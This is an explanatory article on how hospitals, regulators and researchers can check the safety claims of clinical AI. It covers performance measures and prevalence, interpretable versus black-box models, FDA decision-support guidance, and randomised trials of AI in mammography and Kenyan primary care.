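# Checking the Safety of Clinical AI: Transparency, Audits and Local Testing

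## What a safety claim about clinical AI says, and who can check it

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and informs the diagnosis, treatment or monitoring of patients. Hospitals use it to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, look for disease in scans and photographs, and write clinical notes. They mostly buy it from a vendor, usually the company that developed it, and that company supplies most of what they know about its safety when they buy it. *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians used AI in their work and 88% said validation by a trusted entity would make them comfortable adopting it. Whether hospitals and regulators can validate the software themselves depends on exactly what the vendor has claimed and who has the information needed to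 test that claim.

### Three kinds of tool

A risk score is a predictive model that runs inside the electronic health record and turns a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and history into a number. Epic, a large American supplier of health records software, sells one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, according to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019), and staff get an alert when the score passes a level the hospital has chosen.

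IDx-DR is an image reader, an AI that looks for disease in a picture. It analyses four photographs of a diabetic patient's retinas and reports whether they show diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. No doctor needs to interpret the photographs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised it in 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

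A generative tool uses a language model to write text. The most common kind in clinics is the ambient scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the note. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and the scribe's note recorded that the splint had been applied. Errors in a note are much harder to count than errors in a risk score, which can only be too high or too low, because a note can be wrong in as many ways as any other prose.

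### The parts of a claim

A safety claim is a statement that a tool, when used for a specified purpose on specified patients, performs at a stated level or causes harm no more often than a stated rate. To test the claim, a person needs to know the purpose, the patients, the threshold at which the tool raises an alert, the measure of performance, the standard used to decide whether the tool was right, and the level of performance that counts as good enough.

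The trial behind IDx-DR supplied all five. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The tool was meant to pick out those who should see an eye specialist. The cut-off was "more than mild" disease, defined as level 35 or above on a standard severity scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina. The investigators judged the tool's results against gradings by a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which worked from wider and better photographs than the tool had. After discussion with the FDA, they decided in advance that the tool had to catch more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It caught 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. The confidence interval on the first figure ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true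 rate could be a little under the passing mark. But anyone with the same camera and an independent grader could repeat the test and, if the claim is false, show that it is.

The claim also applies only to the trial's patients and conditions. In the trial, the tool gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whom the reading centre could grade. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested it on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital, and only 63.4% got a result. Staff could not obtain a picture for 10.5%, and the software rejected the pictures of the remaining 26.1%. The trial's operators could retake bad photographs and gave pupil-widening drops to about a quarter of patients; the German protocol allowed neither. Some of the German photographs were also taken with a second model of camera, while the FDA's authorisation names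 only one. The German results do not refute the trial, but a clinic that skips the drops is using the tool in a way that the original claim did not cover.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement in a generative tool's output. The figure alone doesn't specify what makes a hallucination severe, who judged the output, or whether the 100,000 are words, sentences or summaries. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office announced that its investigation had found the company's metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate, Healthcare Dive reported. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, the settlement requires the company either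 to define such metrics and explain how it calculates them, or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. That seems the right remedy, because nobody can tell which side was correct without knowing what was counted and who judged it.

The choice of measure can greatly change how safe a clinical AI appears. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined 100 summaries of real emergency visits written by GPT-4, now an old model. Ten per cent contained an inaccuracy, 42% contained a hallucination and 47% omitted something clinically relevant. A third had no error of any kind, and only three errors had the potential to cause permanent harm or worse. From these results, a vendor could truthfully advertise the summaries as 90% accurate, while a critic could truthfully call two in three defective. *A framework to assess clinical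 safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025), which comes from a company that makes AI scribes, proposes rules for defining and counting such errors.

Whether a claim about a tool holds also depends on the purpose it is judged for. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a comparison of two scribes with ordinary note-taking. Some measures of physician burnout improved, but the notes still contained clinically significant inaccuracies. A claim that a scribe relieves doctors may therefore be true even if its notes are not safe. Even the definition of the disease can be disputed, as it was between Epic and the researchers who tested its sepsis score at the University of Michigan.

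The phrase "clinically validated" includes none of the five parts. Chauhan, a family physician and former telehealth executive, calls it a sales tactic. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that the term is ill defined and that readers may mistake it for approval for clinical use.

### The measures, and what prevalence does to them

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that sensitivity and specificity are calculated by grouping patients by their true state, which nobody knows when the alert sounds. Positive predictive value is calculated over the alerts themselves,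 so it is the figure that matters to the nurse who has to answer one.

Vendors can quote a general sensitivity and specificity for a tool, but not a general positive predictive value, because that depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. In an invented example, two hospitals each run a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients.

| | Hospital A (5% prevalence) | Hospital B (1% prevalence) |
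|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 50 | 10 |
| True alerts (80% of them) | 40 | 8 |
| Patients without the condition | 950 | 990 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 95 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 40 of 135, about 30% | 8 of 107, about 7% |

The tool is unchanged and its usefulness has collapsed. The number of false alerts hardly moves between the two hospitals; the true ones have mostly gone. Staff at Hospital A answer between two and three false alerts for each real case, and staff at Hospital B answer about twelve. The general formula is:

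positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the tool classifies correctly, does not show the problem. At Hospital B the tool classifies 899 of 1,000 patients correctly, while software that never raised an alert would classify 990 correctly.

Whether the tool is still worth using at Hospital B depends on how harmful a false alert is. Van Calster and colleagues recommend measuring net benefit, which is the number of true alerts minus the number of false alerts weighted by their harm. Suppose the staff would accept up to nine false alerts for each true one, so that a false alert counts one ninth as much. The tool's net benefit at Hospital A is then 40 − 95/9, or about 29 per 1,000 patients. At Hospital B it is 8 − 99/9, or −3, so the hospital would do better to switch the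 tool off. The example is generous in assuming that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, which may not be true in practice.

Both also change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more patients but raises more false alarms. CAP Today cites a company report that gave Epic's sepsis score a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4%, and 50% at a threshold of 40%. A buyer can't use either number without knowing its threshold. Van Calster and colleagues argue that choosing the threshold is a medical decision. Their example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% here, which means accepting nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer they treat properly. At that threshold, the model flagged 414 of the 434 cancers in a group of 894 women, along with 164 benign tumours.

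AUROC summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing one. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Vendors often quote it, and it is a reasonable measure of how well a model ranks patients, but it measures nothing else. If someone divided every risk from the ovarian model by 100, the AUROC would not change, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would fall below any sensible threshold for surgery.

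Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. Of the patients to whom a model gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. The ovarian model had an excellent AUROC of 0.91 in those 894 women, but they had 23% more cancers than it predicted. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models of ten-year heart risk that had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776, but would have led to different treatment decisions. The second had the slightly higher AUROC but was the worse one to use because it overestimated risk. With the threshold at 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the first.

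Calibration is also the property most likely to fail when a hospital adopts a tool developed elsewhere. A model trained on very sick patients at a university hospital will tend to overestimate risk in a district hospital, even if it still ranks the patients correctly.

### Secrecy and complexity

People call a model a "black box" either because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) separates these two meanings and notes that a secret model can be simple. Rudin's example, from outside medicine, is COMPAS, a secret but probably simple score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Rudin also notes that owners have a reason to make their models complicated, since a simple formula is harder to sell if a rival might reconstruct it from its outputs.

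An open-weight model is the reverse case. Anyone can download, run and examine its learned parameters, but even if nothing about the model is secret, a reader finds only an enormous list of numbers, none of which means much alone. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an earlier difficulty, in model training, which is so sensitive to its starting conditions and so full of feedback that researchers struggle to follow how it produces a given model. *How the machine thinks* identifies readers' lack of technical training as another source of opacity, which a small clinic may face even with a published formula.

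Secrecy and complexity can both make a tool opaque, but they need different remedies. A contract or a law can reduce or end secrecy, but it can't make the tool less complex. In either case, a hospital can still calculate the tool's positive predictive value if it logs the alerts and knows what happened to the patients. But without knowing how the tool works, the hospital can't foresee how it will behave on new patients.

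### Who holds what

The vendor has the code, the training data, the results of its own tests (including any it did not publish), the record of changes to the software, and the complaints from all its customers. It generally does not know what happened to a hospital's patients after the tool produced its output unless the hospital tells it. A vendor may not have every part of its own product either. Chauhan describes AI scribes that send the audio to one company for transcription and the text to another company's language model.

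The hospital has the patient outcomes and knows how common each condition is on its wards, whether staff act on the alerts, and what its clinicians complain about. It can use this information to check performance directly, as researchers did for a malnutrition score in use at the Mount Sinai health system in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*. It cannot see the training data, so it may find that a tool works badly without finding out why, and it cannot see how the tool performs elsewhere. An independent practice has the same kinds of information on a smaller scale, but Chauhan complains that it has nobody to analyse them.

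The regulator has the developer's submission and any reports of serious injuries and malfunctions that reach it after the tool goes on sale. It can compare results across hospitals, which no single hospital can do, but it does not routinely see patient outcomes. It has this information only for tools it treats as medical devices. Chauhan writes that products sold as scribes or administrative summarisers fall outside device regulation, and that no external body has examined their performance or safety. Texas used its law on deceptive trade practices to act against Pieces.

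### Four views of where the check should come from

Rudin argues that hospitals should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough for a person to see how they reach an answer. Others would judge a model by its results, as medicine already does with electroconvulsive therapy, which works well against severe depression though nobody knows how. *Data over dialogue* (2025) sets out their case. Many developers and regulators follow the example of IDx-DR, where the company runs the tests and a public agency reviews them before the tool goes on sale. Still others think each hospital should test a tool on its own patients, repeatedly and with help from outside auditors, because performance varies with place and time. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues,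 2023) both argue that performance varies in this way.

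## The case for models whose reasoning can be read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the usual remedy for a black box, keeping it and adding an explanation, is a mistake wherever a wrong answer can do serious harm. This "post-hoc explanation" typically comes from a second model, built afterwards to imitate the first in terms a person can follow. Rudin objects that the second model must sometimes be wrong about the first. A hospital could discard the black box and use the explanation instead if the two matched on every case. If they agree on 90% of patients, the explanation is wrong for one in ten, and the doctor can't tell which patients those are.

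Even perfect agreement between two models' answers would not show that one explains the other, because they can reach the same answer in different ways. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, the secret score used in American courts. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a simple model that uses race can predict the scores fairly well while being wrong about how COMPAS produces them. Other explanations are true but leave out too much. Heat maps, for example, show which parts of an image affected the output but not how.

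Rudin also has practical objections to opaque models. People who use a score often know something it leaves out. Judges are supposed to combine the COMPAS score with the seriousness of the current charge, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score ignores it. A doctor with a readable model can see which factors it includes and adjust for the others. Complex models also lead to more clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, well over half of all assessments will contain an error.

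Her alternative is the interpretable model, whose designers restrict its form so that a person can follow how the inputs produce the output. What counts as readable varies by field. For the tables of numbers in a health record, a readable model usually uses few inputs and combines them simply.

### A points score

Doctors have written hundreds of scoring systems by hand, in which each finding earns a small whole number of points and the total corresponds to a risk. Rudin's worked example uses five items to predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, as does each of three kinds of prior arrest record, and being 40 or over subtracts one.

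| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old whose record earns one further point scores 2, for a risk of 73.1%. These risks all come from one formula, risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(points − 1)), so the table and the five items are the entire model. Anyone can check a result by hand, or see that a new job, for example, doesn't affect the score.

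This score looks handmade, but a machine learning program called RiskSLIM produced it. The program searches for the whole-number weights between −10 and 10 that minimise

average prediction error on past cases + λ × number of items in the score.

The designer sets λ, the penalty for each extra item. In a related version that simply counts wrong predictions, a λ of 0.01 means that an item is included only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the weights must be whole numbers. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is easier but tends to lose accuracy. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a score by hand before turning to the program, which helped to produce a World Health Organization screening questionnaire for adult attention deficit disorder.

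### A generalised additive model

A points score is crude about quantities such as age, where risk rarely jumps at a round number. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write it as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

In their main example, y is whether a patient with pneumonia dies, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g turns p into log odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The baseline is β₀, and the program learns a curve f from the data for each input, such as age or temperature. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A fuller version adds terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as coloured grids.

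The age curve shows how to read such a model. It is flat at −0.27 from age 18 to 50, rises slowly until about 66 and then quickly, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. The baseline death rate is near 10%, or −2.2 in log odds. If nothing else about the patient changes the total, someone under 50 has a risk of about 8%, and someone aged 86 has a risk of about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log odds, which more than doubles the odds of death.

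Some features of the curves reflect the records more than the disease. Risk jumps slightly at 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's insurance or habits. The heart rate curve is flat between 40 and 120, and Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no heart rates in that range. The people who compiled the records had apparently entered normal rates as zero for 91% of patients. A developer who looked only at the model's overall accuracy would probably have missed this.

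### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, including one that said patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

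The pattern was real because patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had kept their death rate down.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients. They gave up on the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

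Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Their additive model again gave asthma a score below zero, meaning it lowered the predicted risk, and anyone could see this on the model's graph. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

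To repair the model, an expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average predicted risk unchanged. But the expert has to use medical knowledge to decide how high to redraw the curve, because the records don't show what happens to people with asthma and pneumonia who stay at home.

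This is the best evidence for Rudin's position, because an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the fault. The test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so the asthma rule is correct for them, and removing it would probably lower the model's score slightly. A trial in which the model decided admissions might have exposed the fault, but it would have put patients at risk. Still, reading the model worked here because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous. The chest pain curve is less obviously absurd, and any number of readers could miss a wrong curve that looks plausible.

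### Do readable models cost accuracy?

Many researchers assume that a model must be complicated to be accurate. If they are right, a readable model may miss patients whom a black box would catch. Caruana and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset, where the task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUROCs.

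| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive models lost essentially no accuracy. The table has no neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that the additive model matched the best networks from the 1990s on the pneumonia data. The type of readable model matters, though. On the 1990s project's other pneumonia dataset, a neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. Caruana and colleagues give no additive result for that dataset.

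The readmission model was also too large to read in full. It had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, and nobody will study that many graphs. Caruana and colleagues instead explained individual predictions by listing the terms that added most to a patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% risk, the top four were counts of past hospital visits. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, such a list is faithful to the prediction, but a term with a dangerous curve could rank so low that nobody looks at it for years.

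Rudin argues that simple and complex models normally perform about equally well when the data are tables with meaningful columns. She cites studies of medical records in which logistic regression did as well as deep neural networks. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, but her team improved the predictions by more than that because readable results helped them find errors in the data. She suggests that simple models can do this well because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and if that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that an accurate one exists for any particular disease.

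The case is weaker for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a short list of inputs therefore doesn't help a reader follow the reasoning. Rudin describes neural networks with an added layer that stores parts of training pictures as prototypes. To identify a bird, the network measures how closely parts of the new photograph resemble prototypes such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, then uses a weighted sum of these similarities to choose an answer. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. But her example uses photographs of birds rather than chest X-rays. The network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a reader can see which parts it matched but not why it rated them as similar.

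Rudin offers no readable model for text. A points-based score can't write a visit note, so her advice doesn't help a hospital choose between two AI scribes.

These comparisons all date from 2019 or earlier, too early to cover the complex models that hospitals are buying in 2026. Rudin proposes a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would produce newer comparisons by requiring anyone selling a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Vendors have little reason to volunteer that figure, since a simple formula is hard to sell, but hospitals could ask for it before they buy, without waiting for a law.

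### Software whose basis a clinician can review

American law already treats some software more leniently if clinicians can check its reasoning. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The statute, as published on the US government's govinfo site, sets four conditions. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a laboratory test or sensor. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's details or clinical guidelines. It must support or advise a health professional. And it must enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. IDx-DR fails the first condition because it reads photographs, so it would not qualify even if clinicians could review its reasoning.

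The health secretary can bring exempt software back under regulation after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment.

The "basis" for a recommendation could mean the model's actual working, which is what Rudin would want, or just a description of where the recommendation came from. Guidance from the FDA (2022) leaned towards a description. It recommended a plain-language account of the inputs, the data, the validation studies and the "logic or methods", even for complex or proprietary software, so a secret neural network could in principle qualify. But the FDA also wanted clinicians to understand how the logic applied to the individual patient. One of its examples was software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggested follow-up options after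 a mammogram. The software failed the fourth condition partly because clinicians could not learn which key variables had influenced a recommendation.

The FDA replaced this guidance in January 2026. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, describes the new interpretation.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account of the method | Summary of the "logic or methods" | Summary of the "general approach" |
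| Risk score for a disease | Fails the third condition, so it is a device | Can still fail, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one output is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions |
| Urgent decisions | Count against software under the third and fourth conditions | Count against it under the fourth only |
| Sepsis alarm | Device | Device |

The second row makes the most practical difference. Software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test no longer needs FDA review. The same software remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the prediction. Epic's sepsis score fits the description of a sepsis alarm, so it has no obvious exemption under the new policy. Faruq and Deoras give examples of "clinically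 appropriate" but do not define it, which leaves vendors considerable room to decide what it means.

The FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger find the new treatment of single recommendations a bit confusing, because software that gives only one recommendation still fails the third condition as written. Critics of the 2022 version had argued that it added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026). The text of the exemption gives their argument some support, since it mentions neither risk scores nor urgency.

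Neither version gives vendors much reason to build a readable model. Under the 2022 version, a five-line points score for heart disease was a device, as a neural network for the same purpose would have been. Since January 2026, the FDA may choose not to regulate either if the label describes the general approach, the data and the validation results. Such a label for the pneumonia model could have listed asthma as an input and reported an excellent AUROC, but a clinician reading it would not have learned that asthma lowered the score.

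## The case for judging models by their results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should likewise use a model if careful tests show that it is accurate and that patients benefit, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

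### London's argument

London traces the demand for explanation to fields such as structural engineering. Engineers can justify the design of a bridge because they understand the forces on it almost completely. Medical knowledge is rarely that complete, and treatments based on medical theories have often done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of a cancerous breast as possible on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, which clinical trials eventually proved false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and the investigators stopped the trial early because more of them were getting cancer and dying.

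London concludes that there is often better evidence for a tested result than for the theory offered to explain it. A doctor's judgement is opaque too, since the reasons a doctor gives may be rationalisations. Software is at least easy to test on thousands of cases. If a hospital insists on a simpler, less accurate model, some patients will go undiagnosed. London calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

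London's view conflicts with Rudin's less than it seems to. Rudin would forbid a black box only where a readable model performs equally well, and London objects to readable models that perform worse. They differ more over what reading a model achieves. London objects to using the pneumonia model's asthma rule to decide on admissions, but not to the rule itself, and would approve a model only for the exact decision on which someone has tested it. But someone has to notice that a new use is a different decision, which is easier if they can read the model.

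Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors good grounds for trusting a model's output about an individual patient. They recommend rigorous validation instead, both on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere.

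Under this view, a vendor must provide more than an AUROC. London also asks for trials that compare the tool with usual care and measure outcomes that matter to patients, and for regular audits once the tool is in use.

### What a randomised trial measures

An accuracy study compares a tool's output with the truth. A randomised trial assigns the tool to patients or clinicians at random, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average, and then compares the patients' outcomes. It therefore measures the effect of the tool and the clinician together.

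A tool's accuracy and its benefit to patients can be very different. Suppose clinicians make a serious mistake in 50 of every 1,000 visits and a tool catches 40 of them. An accuracy study would report a sensitivity of 80%. But if clinicians act on half of those 40 warnings, and a quarter of the corrections change how the patient fares, only five patients per 1,000 visits benefit. Bad advice that clinicians follow would reduce the net benefit further. A less accurate tool that clinicians understood and acted on could do more good, so someone who cares only about results has reason to care about readability too.

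### Mammography in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In the MASAI trial, AI software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned in 2021 and 2022.

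The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This rate is a good test of safety because it includes women whom screening wrongly reassured, along with those whose tumours grew quickly afterwards.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
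| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The protocol allowed the AI group's interval cancer rate to be up to 20% higher than the other group's. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI narrowly passed. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The title of ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) is therefore too strong. The AI group did have fewer such cancers, but Gommers and colleagues report those counts only descriptively.

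The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret, because sensitivity goes up even if the extra cancers found would never have caused harm. It is somewhat reassuring that the gain was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest kind, which may never spread. Measuring the effect on deaths from breast cancer would take much longer.

ICT&health also reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. Together with the final results, they make a strong case for the Swedish arrangement, and the investigators did not have to explain how the software scores a scan. The case doesn't extend to a hospital that lets the software dismiss scans without a radiologist looking at them. When the final results came out, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported,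 according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, at set points in the visit. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal with advice, and the officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

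Penda and OpenAI ran the first large evaluation themselves. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. All the clinicians who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved the care they gave. But the share of patients who later said they were not feeling better was 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Reviewers who see only the notes may also mistake better notes for better care. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, reviewed the notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% when doctors reviewed them.

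A randomised trial followed, funded by the Gates Foundation and reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no part in designing or analysing the trial. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know either, then decided which treatments had failed. A treatment had failed if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

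Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Because the result changes direction with the adjustment, it is weak evidence of benefit. The investigators had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller gain.

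The notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice wholly or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232, and the panel judged their decision unjustified in 716. An accuracy study would have covered the quality of the advice but not how officers responded to it.

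Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but in their discussion they warn against reading the result as proof that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group, and reviewers attributed none of these cases to the tool. With so few events, the trial could have missed a rare harm or a rare benefit. A Penda clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Such a case could matter a great deal to a family without visibly changing an average over thousands of visits for coughs and fevers.

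### How few tools have had a trial

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main outcome was something like survival or serious illness. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices, and three of those had a registered trial. Not all 34 trials were randomised. The search took trial registrations from the FDA's summaries, so it would miss many trials that universities ran after a product went on sale. The true number is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher for trials to be common.

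Reviews that start from published trials find more of them, though the evidence is limited in other ways. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) covers 54 randomised trials, each of a different system, so no system had a second trial in the review to confirm the first. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found 73 trials of generative tools published by early April 2026. The median trial had 100 participants. Only 14 of the 74 reports concerned support for clinical decisions, and 17 used written cases or standardised scenarios instead of ordinary patients. The evidence is better in heart medicine, where *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (2026) found 31 trials with about 1.69 million patients.

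The published results are also suspiciously good. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues counted 86 trials, 81% of which reported a positive result on their main outcome. Abulibdeh and colleagues say that negative findings are rarely published.

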